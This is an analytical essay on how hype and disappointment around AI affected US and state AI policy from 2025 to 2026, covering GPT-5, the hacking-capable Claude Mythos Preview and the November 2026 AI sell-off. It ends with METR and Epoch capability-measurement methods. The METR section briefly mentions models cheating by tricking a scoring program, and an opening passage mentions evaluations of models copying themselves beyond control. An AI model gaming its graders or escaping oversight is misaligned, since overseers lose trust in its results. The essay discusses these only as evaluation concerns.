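METR's safety findings were reassuring too. It judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create a risk of AI automating AI research, or of models copying themselves and operating beyond anyone's control. Those risks are different from the risk of a criminal using a model to break into computers. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's November report, so the report was not fully independent. Even so, an official who said in August 2025 that the latest model was not a catastrophe had reasonable support, though the available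 evidence did not support the further conclusion that progress was running out.

### What the White House concluded

Two days after the release, David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong," according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He was pleased that five American companies were competing closely and that none had gained all the power. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, quotes him as adding that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

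Sacks was mainly arguing against one scenario, in which a single model rapidly improves itself and leaves every rival behind. The close competition was decent evidence that this had not happened, but not that the models were safe, because five companies can approach the same dangerous capability together. Sacks also welcomed open-source models that offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, though the lower price helps criminals as well as legitimate customers. He acknowledged that the situation could change.

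Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". A single release could not prove that, because GPT-5's reception depended partly on which model OpenAI chose to give that name, and other companies were developing models too. Krishnan's post fits Leicht's prediction that a slump would discredit the experts who had forecast fast progress.

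Transformer warned that policymakers might accept the popular story of a slowdown and lose urgency, and that the most serious result of GPT-5's launch might be "a false sense of security" among people like Sacks. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that releasing better models gradually would give institutions time to adjust. According to Transformer, this had mostly worked until GPT-5, whose reception might have undone much of the benefit.

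The mood was much worse among commentators and officials than among investors. AI shares did not react noticeably to GPT-5, although they fell later that month around the time of the Project NANDA study on business returns. The episode is therefore evidence of how officials respond to a disappointing product, but not of how they would respond to a financial crash.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

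On 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for strong security.

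Finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. An intruder also needs a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and often has to combine several exploits to take control of a machine. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's ability to do this worried Anthropic's staff most. In internal tests, the model could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic says the model found nearly all the flaws, and developed many of the exploits, without human guidance.

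Sacks had written that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Mythos Preview was consistent with that claim, since people at Anthropic had told it what to look for, but an attacker could do the same. The model could also be dangerous even if Krishnan was right about AGI, because it needed only one skill at a very high level.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

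A company has an interest in describing its product as uniquely powerful, but tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the main claim. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending or monitoring the network, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies.

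AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in three of ten. A government that had tested only the earlier version would have had outdated results, even though the model's name had not changed.

### The White House turns to testing

Officials reacted quickly. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to its model from about 50 organisations to 120. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA)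 was using the model to search for flaws in Microsoft's products.

On 5 May the government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards for these tests.

For a few weeks a much stricter policy seemed possible. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might license AI models the way it approves new medicines. Technology companies and some White House staff objected. The president had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, but withdrew it at the last minute. A leaked draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, according to CSIS, but the final version allowed 30.

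Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out creating a mandatory licence or approval process.

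CSIS considers this a very small change. Sharing models was voluntary even in the earlier draft, and most leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. The order opens by praising the administration for refusing to burden the industry with regulation.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a larger change, partly because it also covers the rest of June. On 12 June the administration barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied to foreign employees of American companies too, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone the next day. The government partly relaxed the restrictions on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request.

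These measures were much stronger than a voluntary testing scheme, but erratic. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos when it lost that access to the ban. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign governments and their safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs in a crisis. It also points out that restricting a model just before release does not slow development of the next one. Officials might have used a narrower measure if they had already agreed on a threshold and a testing procedure.

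### Did the disappointment change policy?

Platformer gives a simple account in which officials dismissed AI safety until Mythos changed their minds. Its author, Casey Newton, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The order of events supports his claim about Mythos better than it supports the idea that GPT-5 had made officials relax.

| Date | Event | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's order on AI safety testing | Weaker |
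| February 2025 | Vice-President JD Vance dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" | Weaker in tone |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Weaker in tone, but testing continues |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, and Sacks declares the "Doomer narratives" wrong | No formal change |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order to curb state AI laws | Weaker |
| May 2026 | CAISI signs three more testing agreements | Stronger |
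| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on advanced AI | Slightly stronger |
| 12–30 June 2026 | The government restricts access to Anthropic's newest models | Much stronger, briefly |

The administration had adopted its relaxed approach well before GPT-5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made this objection within weeks of the release. He pointed out that "causation doesn't run backwards in time" and that Sacks had been describing AI as a race for market share long before the launch. He thought GPT-5 had given officials a new talking point for an existing policy.

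The December order against state laws is the only major weakening in the table that came after GPT-5. But Trump had already called for a single federal framework to override state laws when he presented his AI Action Plan in July 2025, two weeks before GPT-5's release. The administration might well have issued the same order if GPT-5 had been well received.

Mowshowitz still worried that the false impression of a failure could lead the government to make worse decisions. The two positions are compatible, because a disappointing release can't have caused decisions that officials had already made, but it can give them a reason not to reconsider. That effect would be very hard to detect, because it would consist of things officials didn't do, such as calling meetings or ordering tests.

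Estimating how GPT-5's disappointing reception affected White House policy requires knowing what the administration would have done if the model had impressed people. Its policy might have been much the same. Before GPT-5's release, the administration had been moving away from regulation for more than six months, including nearly four when o3 was on sale. An impressive GPT-5 might even have strengthened its desire to help American companies win.

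Mythos caused only part of the reversal. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* covers a proposed framework under which the Pentagon would test models before governments used them. One of the article's two sources said the work began before Mythos was released. The CAISI agreements also built on August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. If officials were already preparing new tests before Mythos, they had not relaxed completely, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence of that preparation.

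Other things had also changed by May. Sacks had recently left his post for a seat on a presidential advisory council. Data centres had become unpopular with many of Trump's voters, and midterm elections were approaching. Hype was no longer investors' main worry about AI. Mythos is still the best explanation for the sudden concern about hacking, because officials met about that model and wrote an order mainly about computer security. But the same announcement might not have had the same effect in September 2025, when Sacks was still in his job and the press was writing about a slowdown.

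Public opinion does not fit Downs's cycle well either. CSIS reports that large majorities of Americans wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if that meant somewhat less innovation. Officials' interest in the risks therefore rose and fell separately from the public's.

### A safety law in the middle of the disappointment

Governments moved in different directions. On 29 September 2025, less than eight weeks after GPT-5's release, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law requiring large AI developers to be more open about safety. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law partly as a response to the federal government's failure to act. In a joint statement, three experts who had advised Newsom predicted that "more frontier breakthroughs will occur".

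The law passed despite opposition from parts of the industry. In the week after GPT-5 came out, the Consumer Technology Association urged Newsom to oppose it and four other AI bills. OpenAI suggested that California treat companies as complying with state law if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or similar agreements.

California's SB 53 is a clear counterexample to the claim that governments always relax when AI disappoints. But it is weak evidence that disappointment has no effect, because the state had done most of the work on the law before the disappointment began. Governor Newsom had commissioned an expert report in 2024, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, describes the signing as the end of a tumultuous year of negotiations. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, only had to keep its supporters on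 board for a few more weeks.

Bills that politicians began drafting in the autumn of 2025 would be a better test. If disappointment discouraged politicians from proposing laws, the resulting gap in legislation would appear a year or more later. SB 53 also shows why a slump might do less damage than the premise implies. Laws drafted while people are worried can take effect after the worry has faded. Peters and Hogwood similarly found that agencies outlast the enthusiasm that creates them.

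The British government did not visibly relax either. In the week after GPT-5's release, when the press was asking whether AI progress had stalled, the prime minister had a new AI adviser, Jade Leung. She kept her job as AISI's chief technology officer, so the prime minister was now advised by someone responsible for testing frontier models.

### How long the masked interval lasted

Most of the eight months between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview don't count towards the masked interval, unless an earlier model had a dangerous ability that nobody found. By 7 April, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for a few weeks, and many of its partners had been using it for several weeks. So the ability must have existed by about the middle of March, perhaps earlier.

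The end of the interval depends on what counts as acting on the danger.

| Response | Date | Time since mid-March |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces the model and restricts access | 7 April | 3 weeks |
| Three more developers agree to government testing | 5 May | 7 weeks |
| Trump signs the executive order | 2 June | 11 weeks |
| Deadline for designing the early-access scheme | 1 August | 20 weeks |

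The government took about 11 weeks to respond if signing the order counts as a response, and at least 20 if only a working scheme counts. Both are shorter than ordinary lawmaking usually takes. But if the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would double about once in 20 weeks.

Low expectations can explain little of that delay. Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials, and the company's claims were public from 7 April. Officials then spent eight weeks arguing about what to do. Disappointment with AI could have mattered more before March, when officials had time to prepare and no emergency to deal with.

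The executive order lists work they had left undone. Trump gave agencies 30 days to issue new instructions for defending civilian government systems and to set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies could coordinate the search for flaws and the release of fixes. Agencies had 60 days to develop the classified tests, choose the threshold, design the early-access scheme and expand the hiring of security specialists. If Trump had ordered the same work on the day GPT-5 came out, all of it would have been due by early October 2025, more than five months before Mythos Preview was finding flaws in every major browser.

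Some government testing had continued. By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of unreleased models. Until then, however, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had not joined OpenAI and Anthropic in CAISI's testing agreements, so a dangerous model from one of those three companies might have reached the public without the same government checks.

The interval would probably have been longer if Anthropic had kept quiet or released the model to everyone. The company chose to disclose the danger and limit access, though no federal law required either. Defenders also had little time before a second company caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was out by early May, and in AISI's tests it completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview AISI tested.

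## Whether a crash makes regulation easier: the sell-off of November 2026

GPT-5 disappointed commentators and some officials, but it didn't cause a financial crash. A crash could instead strengthen governance, because companies that are short of money have less influence over lawmakers. If so, the premise that governance weakens when sentiment falls would be wrong in a crash, and a slump would be a good time to pass strict rules. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is a first, imperfect test of this idea.

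### A weaker industry

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) argues that a crash would leave AI executives distracted and short of money, while journalists turned on them and the public grew angry about the waste. Companies would then struggle to resist organised attempts to restrict them. Remmelt, who was helping activists plan a movement outside the AI safety community, would rather prepare for a crash than for a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to alarm governments. Nobody can predict when such an accident will happen, and a convincing one would mean that models were already dangerously capable.

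He doesn't expect every kind of rule to become easier to pass. Scepticism about AI would be at its height after a crash, and people would ridicule anyone who warned about extremely powerful systems. Campaigners would have to work with groups with other complaints, such as artists whose work developers have copied. Together they might win product liability laws or limits on data collection. Liability could make developers more careful to keep criminals from using their models. Limits on data collection would raise the cost of training, but they wouldn't help a government find out which models can hack into hospitals' computers.

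Others hope for more. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called huw suggested using the lull in lobbying to secure international treaties and controls on large models. Remmelt proposed requiring developers to get approval before selling a model and having independent auditors check the safety tests. Such rules would address hacking and biological weapons directly. But lawmakers would first have to believe that models could do these things, and a crash would make that harder.

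Karthik Tadepalli, who replied to Remmelt on the same forum, thought the US government might prop up AI companies because of competition with China. Remmelt said that a big increase in military contracts, or public funding on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, might change his mind. Knight Lee, commenting on another copy of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, doubted that a crash would much affect how policymakers see AI. Lee thought larger firms would buy the failed ones, customers would keep using the products, and most of the anger would come from investors, who are used to losing money. If Microsoft took over a failing OpenAI, for example, lawmakers would face a richer opponent.

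Companies can also lose a great deal of market value and still have the money to lobby. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, defined by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business. Early in 2026 a commenter pointed out that he could no longer win, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than the bet allowed. AI shares still fell steeply that autumn, but Croucher reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue, at $115.8 billion, was more than double that of a year earlier. Anthropic also completed the largest share offering in history during the sell-off.

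A crash could even give those lobbyists a new argument. According to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026), AI investment helped the US economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and AI shares are a large part of many pension funds. A politician whose constituents have just lost savings may be reluctant to support a law that could push the shares down further. After the dot-com crash, the FTC's chairman similarly argued that slower growth made it more important to know what regulation would cost.

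The dot-com years also provide the best precedent for Remmelt's view, since Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act during that slump. But that law was about honest accounting, so it is weak evidence that a crash makes it easier to stop companies from building something dangerous.

### The bubble as the danger

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, thinks policymakers are too impressed by AI. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he expects an AI crisis to come from people overestimating the technology. He argues that even the industry's critics accept its claim that AI is about to transform the economy. His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, whose 2025 report warned that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. Sanders's staff got that figure by asking ChatGPT to analyse federal job descriptions.

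Scherer's economic argument is strong. The eight most valuable American companies, all technology firms heavily invested in AI, account for nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500. He cites forecasts that the big technology companies will spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Much of the money is borrowed, and many of the loans fall due within a few years. A crash could therefore come even if AI transforms the economy, if it does so more slowly than lenders expected. For example, a data centre that needs eight years to pay for itself will default on a five-year loan if nobody refinances it.

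Scherer's technical argument is much weaker. He thinks language models will always make mistakes because they predict plausible text whether or not it is true, and that agents tend to repeat and amplify those mistakes. But an outside check can catch mistakes, as when an agent tries out an exploit and sees whether it works. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardest simulated network would be very unlikely if errors usually piled up over a long task. Scherer also cites METR's early trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, but METR's later results point towards a speed-up.

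The economic argument doesn't depend on the technical one. Scherer says a crash is a high risk even if AI proves transformative. Financial regulators can examine the loans behind data centres while testing bodies examine the models, so an official could follow his advice on debt and still pay for tests of the models' hacking ability.

Besides better financial supervision, Scherer wants policymakers to reject the industry's narrative altogether, because accepting it keeps the debate on the industry's terms. He has a point, since enthusiasm about AI in 2025 led the Trump administration to loosen its rules. But a government that agreed with him about the models would see little reason to keep testing them. If the bubble then burst as he predicted, that government would still be unprepared for the next model that could find flaws in every major browser.

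### Less hype, less racing

Lower expectations might also make developers more careful. Companies hurry partly because they think the winner of the race will gain an enormous prize. If the prize looks smaller, a company loses less by spending two more months on safety tests.

A company can estimate the cost of such a delay as *p* × *V* + *q* × *S*, where *p* is the added chance that a rival takes the lead, *V* is the value of leading, *q* is the added chance that the company runs out of money, and *S* is what it would be worth if it survived. Suppose that during a boom the lead is worth $100 billion, and the delay adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing it but doesn't make the company more likely to run out of money. The delay then costs $10 billion. If a slump cuts the value of the lead to $40 billion and changes nothing else, the cost falls to $4 billion, and a company that valued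 the extra tests at $7 billion would now run them.

That calculation holds for a company with plenty of cash. If a developer worth $40 billion depends on its next release for income, and waiting adds 20 percentage points to its chance of failing, the slump adds $8 billion to the cost of waiting. This brings the total to $12 billion, more than during the boom. These invented figures illustrate why a slump might make Google more patient and a start-up more reckless. OpenAI is under some of this pressure. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed in two months and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

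High expectations can also make people want to slow down. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, when AI shares were near their peak. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). They had commercial reasons to favour rules that bound their rivals as well as themselves. But if they wanted a slower pace because they expected very powerful models soon, a loss of faith in AI would weaken that motive as well as the urge to race. Governments may keep racing, because a fall in American share prices does not make them less worried about China.

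### How AI shares fell

The Nasdaq closed at a record on 6 October 2026. AI shares were already unsteady when Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and voters backed measures to limit new data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost 9% that day and its competitor AMD lost 17%.

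Some of the losses were brief. The following week, the Nasdaq gained 1.6% in a day and the cloud company CoreWeave 24.7% (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). The Nasdaq then had its worst week since March 2020, falling 10% in the five days to 20 November, and its member companies lost over $4 trillion in value.

In the middle of that week, Bank of America published its monthly survey of fund managers, which covered 169 investors managing a total of $461 billion. The net overweight in technology stock, which is the share of managers holding more than their benchmark minus the share holding less, fell from 37% in October to 12% in November. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) also reports that 52% expected a large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months, and that a record 38% thought companies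 were investing too much.

These investors had become cautious but not yet disillusioned. More of them were still overweight in technology stocks than underweight, and only 3% predicted a recession. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that the bank's strategists saw an end to AI euphoria but not enough fear to make shares a bargain.

| Date (2026) | Markets | Models and politics |
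|---|---|---|
| 6 October | The Nasdaq closes at a record | |
| 3 November | | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq falls 5.5% | |
| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 sets a capability record |
| 17 November | Fund managers report their biggest cut in technology holdings since 2006 | |
| 20 November | The Nasdaq ends the week down 10% | |
| 23 November | | The UN Secretary-General calls for global oversight within a year |
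| 1 December | The S&P 500 is 5.3% below its record, having been 11% below | AISI reports that two models solved its hardest cyber test |
| 3 December | | The White House announces deadlines for outside auditors |
| 4 December | The Nasdaq falls 2.4% | |

The partial recovery makes it uncertain whether the sell-off will become a lasting slump. On 1 December, Nvidia was still 34% below its October record, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Three days later, AI shares were falling again. An investment strategist quoted by NPR thought AI could stay out of favour through 2027.

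### Why investors sold

Financial journalists blamed the November sell-off on politics, debt and doubts about returns. Democrats had promised to regulate AI more strictly and slow the construction of data centres, and had won governorships in states where companies wanted to build, including Texas. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Meta's president as saying that building data centres in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every large cloud company was considering other countries.

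Borrowing had also become more expensive. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, while AI companies still needed to borrow billions of dollars. NPR describes how closely the companies depend on one another. Nvidia owns shares in its customers and lends them money, which they use to buy its chips. If one or two of them ran into trouble, the losses could spread to the others. Nvidia also had its own problems, including the scandal that led its chief executive to resign for part of November.

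It is hard to say how much politics contributed to the fall. The election results were known on Wednesday 4 November, when shares in data-centre companies dropped but the wider market rose. Shares in the large cloud companies, which own many of the data centres, did not fall until the next day. Oreskovic suggests that investors needed time to see what the results meant for business. That is plausible, but commentators can nearly always find a reason for a fall afterwards.

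None of these accounts of the November falls includes a claim that the models had stopped improving. One fund manager quoted in The Straits Times said that the market was moving from "the promise of AI to the price of AI", but had no doubt that AI would transform the world in the long run. An official who read such comments would learn that AI shares were expensive, but would have little reason to think AI was harmless. Governments could relax if they lost belief in what the models can do, rather than in what AI shares are worth.

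December's falls came closer to that. AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) says investors were asking whether AI itself could produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending. Xinhua links OpenAI's missed target to a muted response to GPT-6.2, the model that had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in November. Customers may have had good reasons to be unimpressed, but their reaction was very weak evidence about how well the model could hack.

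Dan Ives, an analyst who usually expects technology shares to rise, responded to the election by predicting that growth in the largest companies' spending would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expected them to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If he is right, their budgets will grow more slowly but won't shrink, and the best models should keep gaining capability fairly quickly.

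### What happened to capability and politics

Four days after the first big fall, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 67 days earlier. At the usual pace of about 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take just over four months. Release dates are too uneven for this to prove that progress had accelerated, but it does show that the best models were still improving during the sell-off.

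The index measures general capability, not danger. The Zero Energy result is more relevant to hacking, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between the two worst falls in AI shares.

Politicians also stayed interested in AI. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reported two days after the 5 November fall that the newly elected Democrats were already working on rules for the technology industry. *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) predicted stiff opposition from the Trump administration, which preferred a hands-off approach. The president can veto bills, so the Democrats' victory does not guarantee any new federal law.

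That month, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would benefit from rules it had helped to write. The objection deserves an answer, but it doesn't depend on the fall in share prices.

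The plan also complicates Remmelt's argument, which assumes that AI companies will resist strict rules until a crash weakens them. Anthropic, one of the leading companies, was asking for some of those rules in the month of its record share offering. If a crash weakened Anthropic more than its competitors, supporters of regulation could lose a powerful ally.

On 23 November, the Monday after the Nasdaq's worst week in six years, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight to back it up. His call does not bind any government, and an agreement between countries would be stronger evidence that a crash makes regulation easier.

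The White House went further on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, but the administration set deadlines for them after shares fell, when it could have let them lapse.

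These events give little support to either the premise that governance weakens or Remmelt's opposing view. The companies signed the underlying commitments on 29 September, a week before the Nasdaq's record, and Amodei's campaign also began in September. The Democrats won their majorities before the worst falls. The crash came too late to have created any of this momentum, though it evidently didn't stop it at once.

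The argument that AI disillusionment weakens governance assumes that officials and investors become disillusioned together. In November, unusually, investors lost confidence while politicians grew more alarmed, and for part of that time the political alarm seems to have driven the market down. If a slump began with disappointing models, officials might still relax, since they would have the same reason as investors to expect less of AI.

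Much of the political alarm had little to do with dangerous capabilities. Voters objected to data centres because they use so much electricity and water. Croucher cites research finding that data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. Restrictions on building would slow the growth of computing power somewhat but would not require anyone to test a model. The backlash is close to the populist reaction that Leicht predicted.

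A slump could also remove what some voters dislike about AI. Croucher suggests that a slower build-out might ease the political pressure on the industry. If companies cancelled their most unpopular projects, some voters might stop caring about AI, and Congress would have less reason to regulate it. People could still go on making the models, which those voters had never objected to, better at hacking.

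### How soon a retreat would show

One month is too short to tell whether the sell-off will weaken oversight. The new Congress won't meet until January 2027, and most organisations set their budgets once a year. A company that needs to save money might cut its safety team because the team earns no revenue, but the cuts could come several months after its shares fall. A government that loses interest might leave vacancies at a testing body unfilled, which outsiders would notice even later.

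The White House deadlines offer an early test of the feared effect. If one of the six companies missed them and blamed its finances, that would be better evidence for the effect than if it said it couldn't find a qualified auditor. Spending on safety would also have to be compared with spending on everything else. A company that cut its safety staff by 10% and its whole workforce by 30% would have a larger share of its staff working on safety than before, but fewer people looking for danger.

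The government took much longer to react to the dot-com crash. The FTC dropped its request for a privacy law almost 19 months after the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000, and Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley after 28 months. If officials moved as slowly this time, a retreat like the FTC's would come in about May 2028, and a law like Sarbanes–Oxley in early 2029.

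## How evaluators can track capability apart from sentiment

In November 2026, an official who wanted to know whether AI was stalling could have looked at measurements of what models could do instead of share prices. Those measurements have their own weaknesses, and somebody has to keep making them when interest in AI fades.

### METR's time horizon

Measuring a time horizon starts with recording how long people take to complete tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

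Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. A model then attempts each task, currently six times, and METR checks for runs in which the model cheated, for example by tricking the scoring program.

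The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is its time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Task length | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
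| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A curve with *h* = 4 hours and β = 1 fits all four, so the time horizon is four hours. Real results don't fit a curve this neatly, so software searches for the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a task from a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task on its own.

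The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. METR (2026) explains that the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is one hour in this example. Models in the original paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

To estimate the margin of error, METR draws thousands of random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each. If a few tasks have a large effect on the result, the horizon varies a lot from sample to sample, so the margin is wide.

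### Why the time horizon is so uncertain

For Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide mainly because METR had few long tasks. In March 2026 it had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. A model that succeeds at most of the longest tasks could have a horizon slightly or far beyond them.

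The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as eight hours long could take two hours, or 32.

These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks listed as longest probably include some that take less time than estimated, which makes the best models look more capable than they are. METR calculates that correcting for this might shorten their horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction. METR underestimates how hard some tasks are because it ignores people's failed attempts, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

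The slope of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had only improved. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve to test whether longer tasks are steadily harder for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. The paper doesn't dispute that horizons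 have grown exponentially. The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so the finding matters more for interpreting the early part of the trend than for interpreting current results.

Changing the tasks can change the measured trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Comparing GPT-5's old result with a newer model's result on the expanded set would have exaggerated the progress between them.

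### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope α. Epoch AI connects them with the formula

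expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. So a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

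Suppose that one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. Rearranging the formula gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

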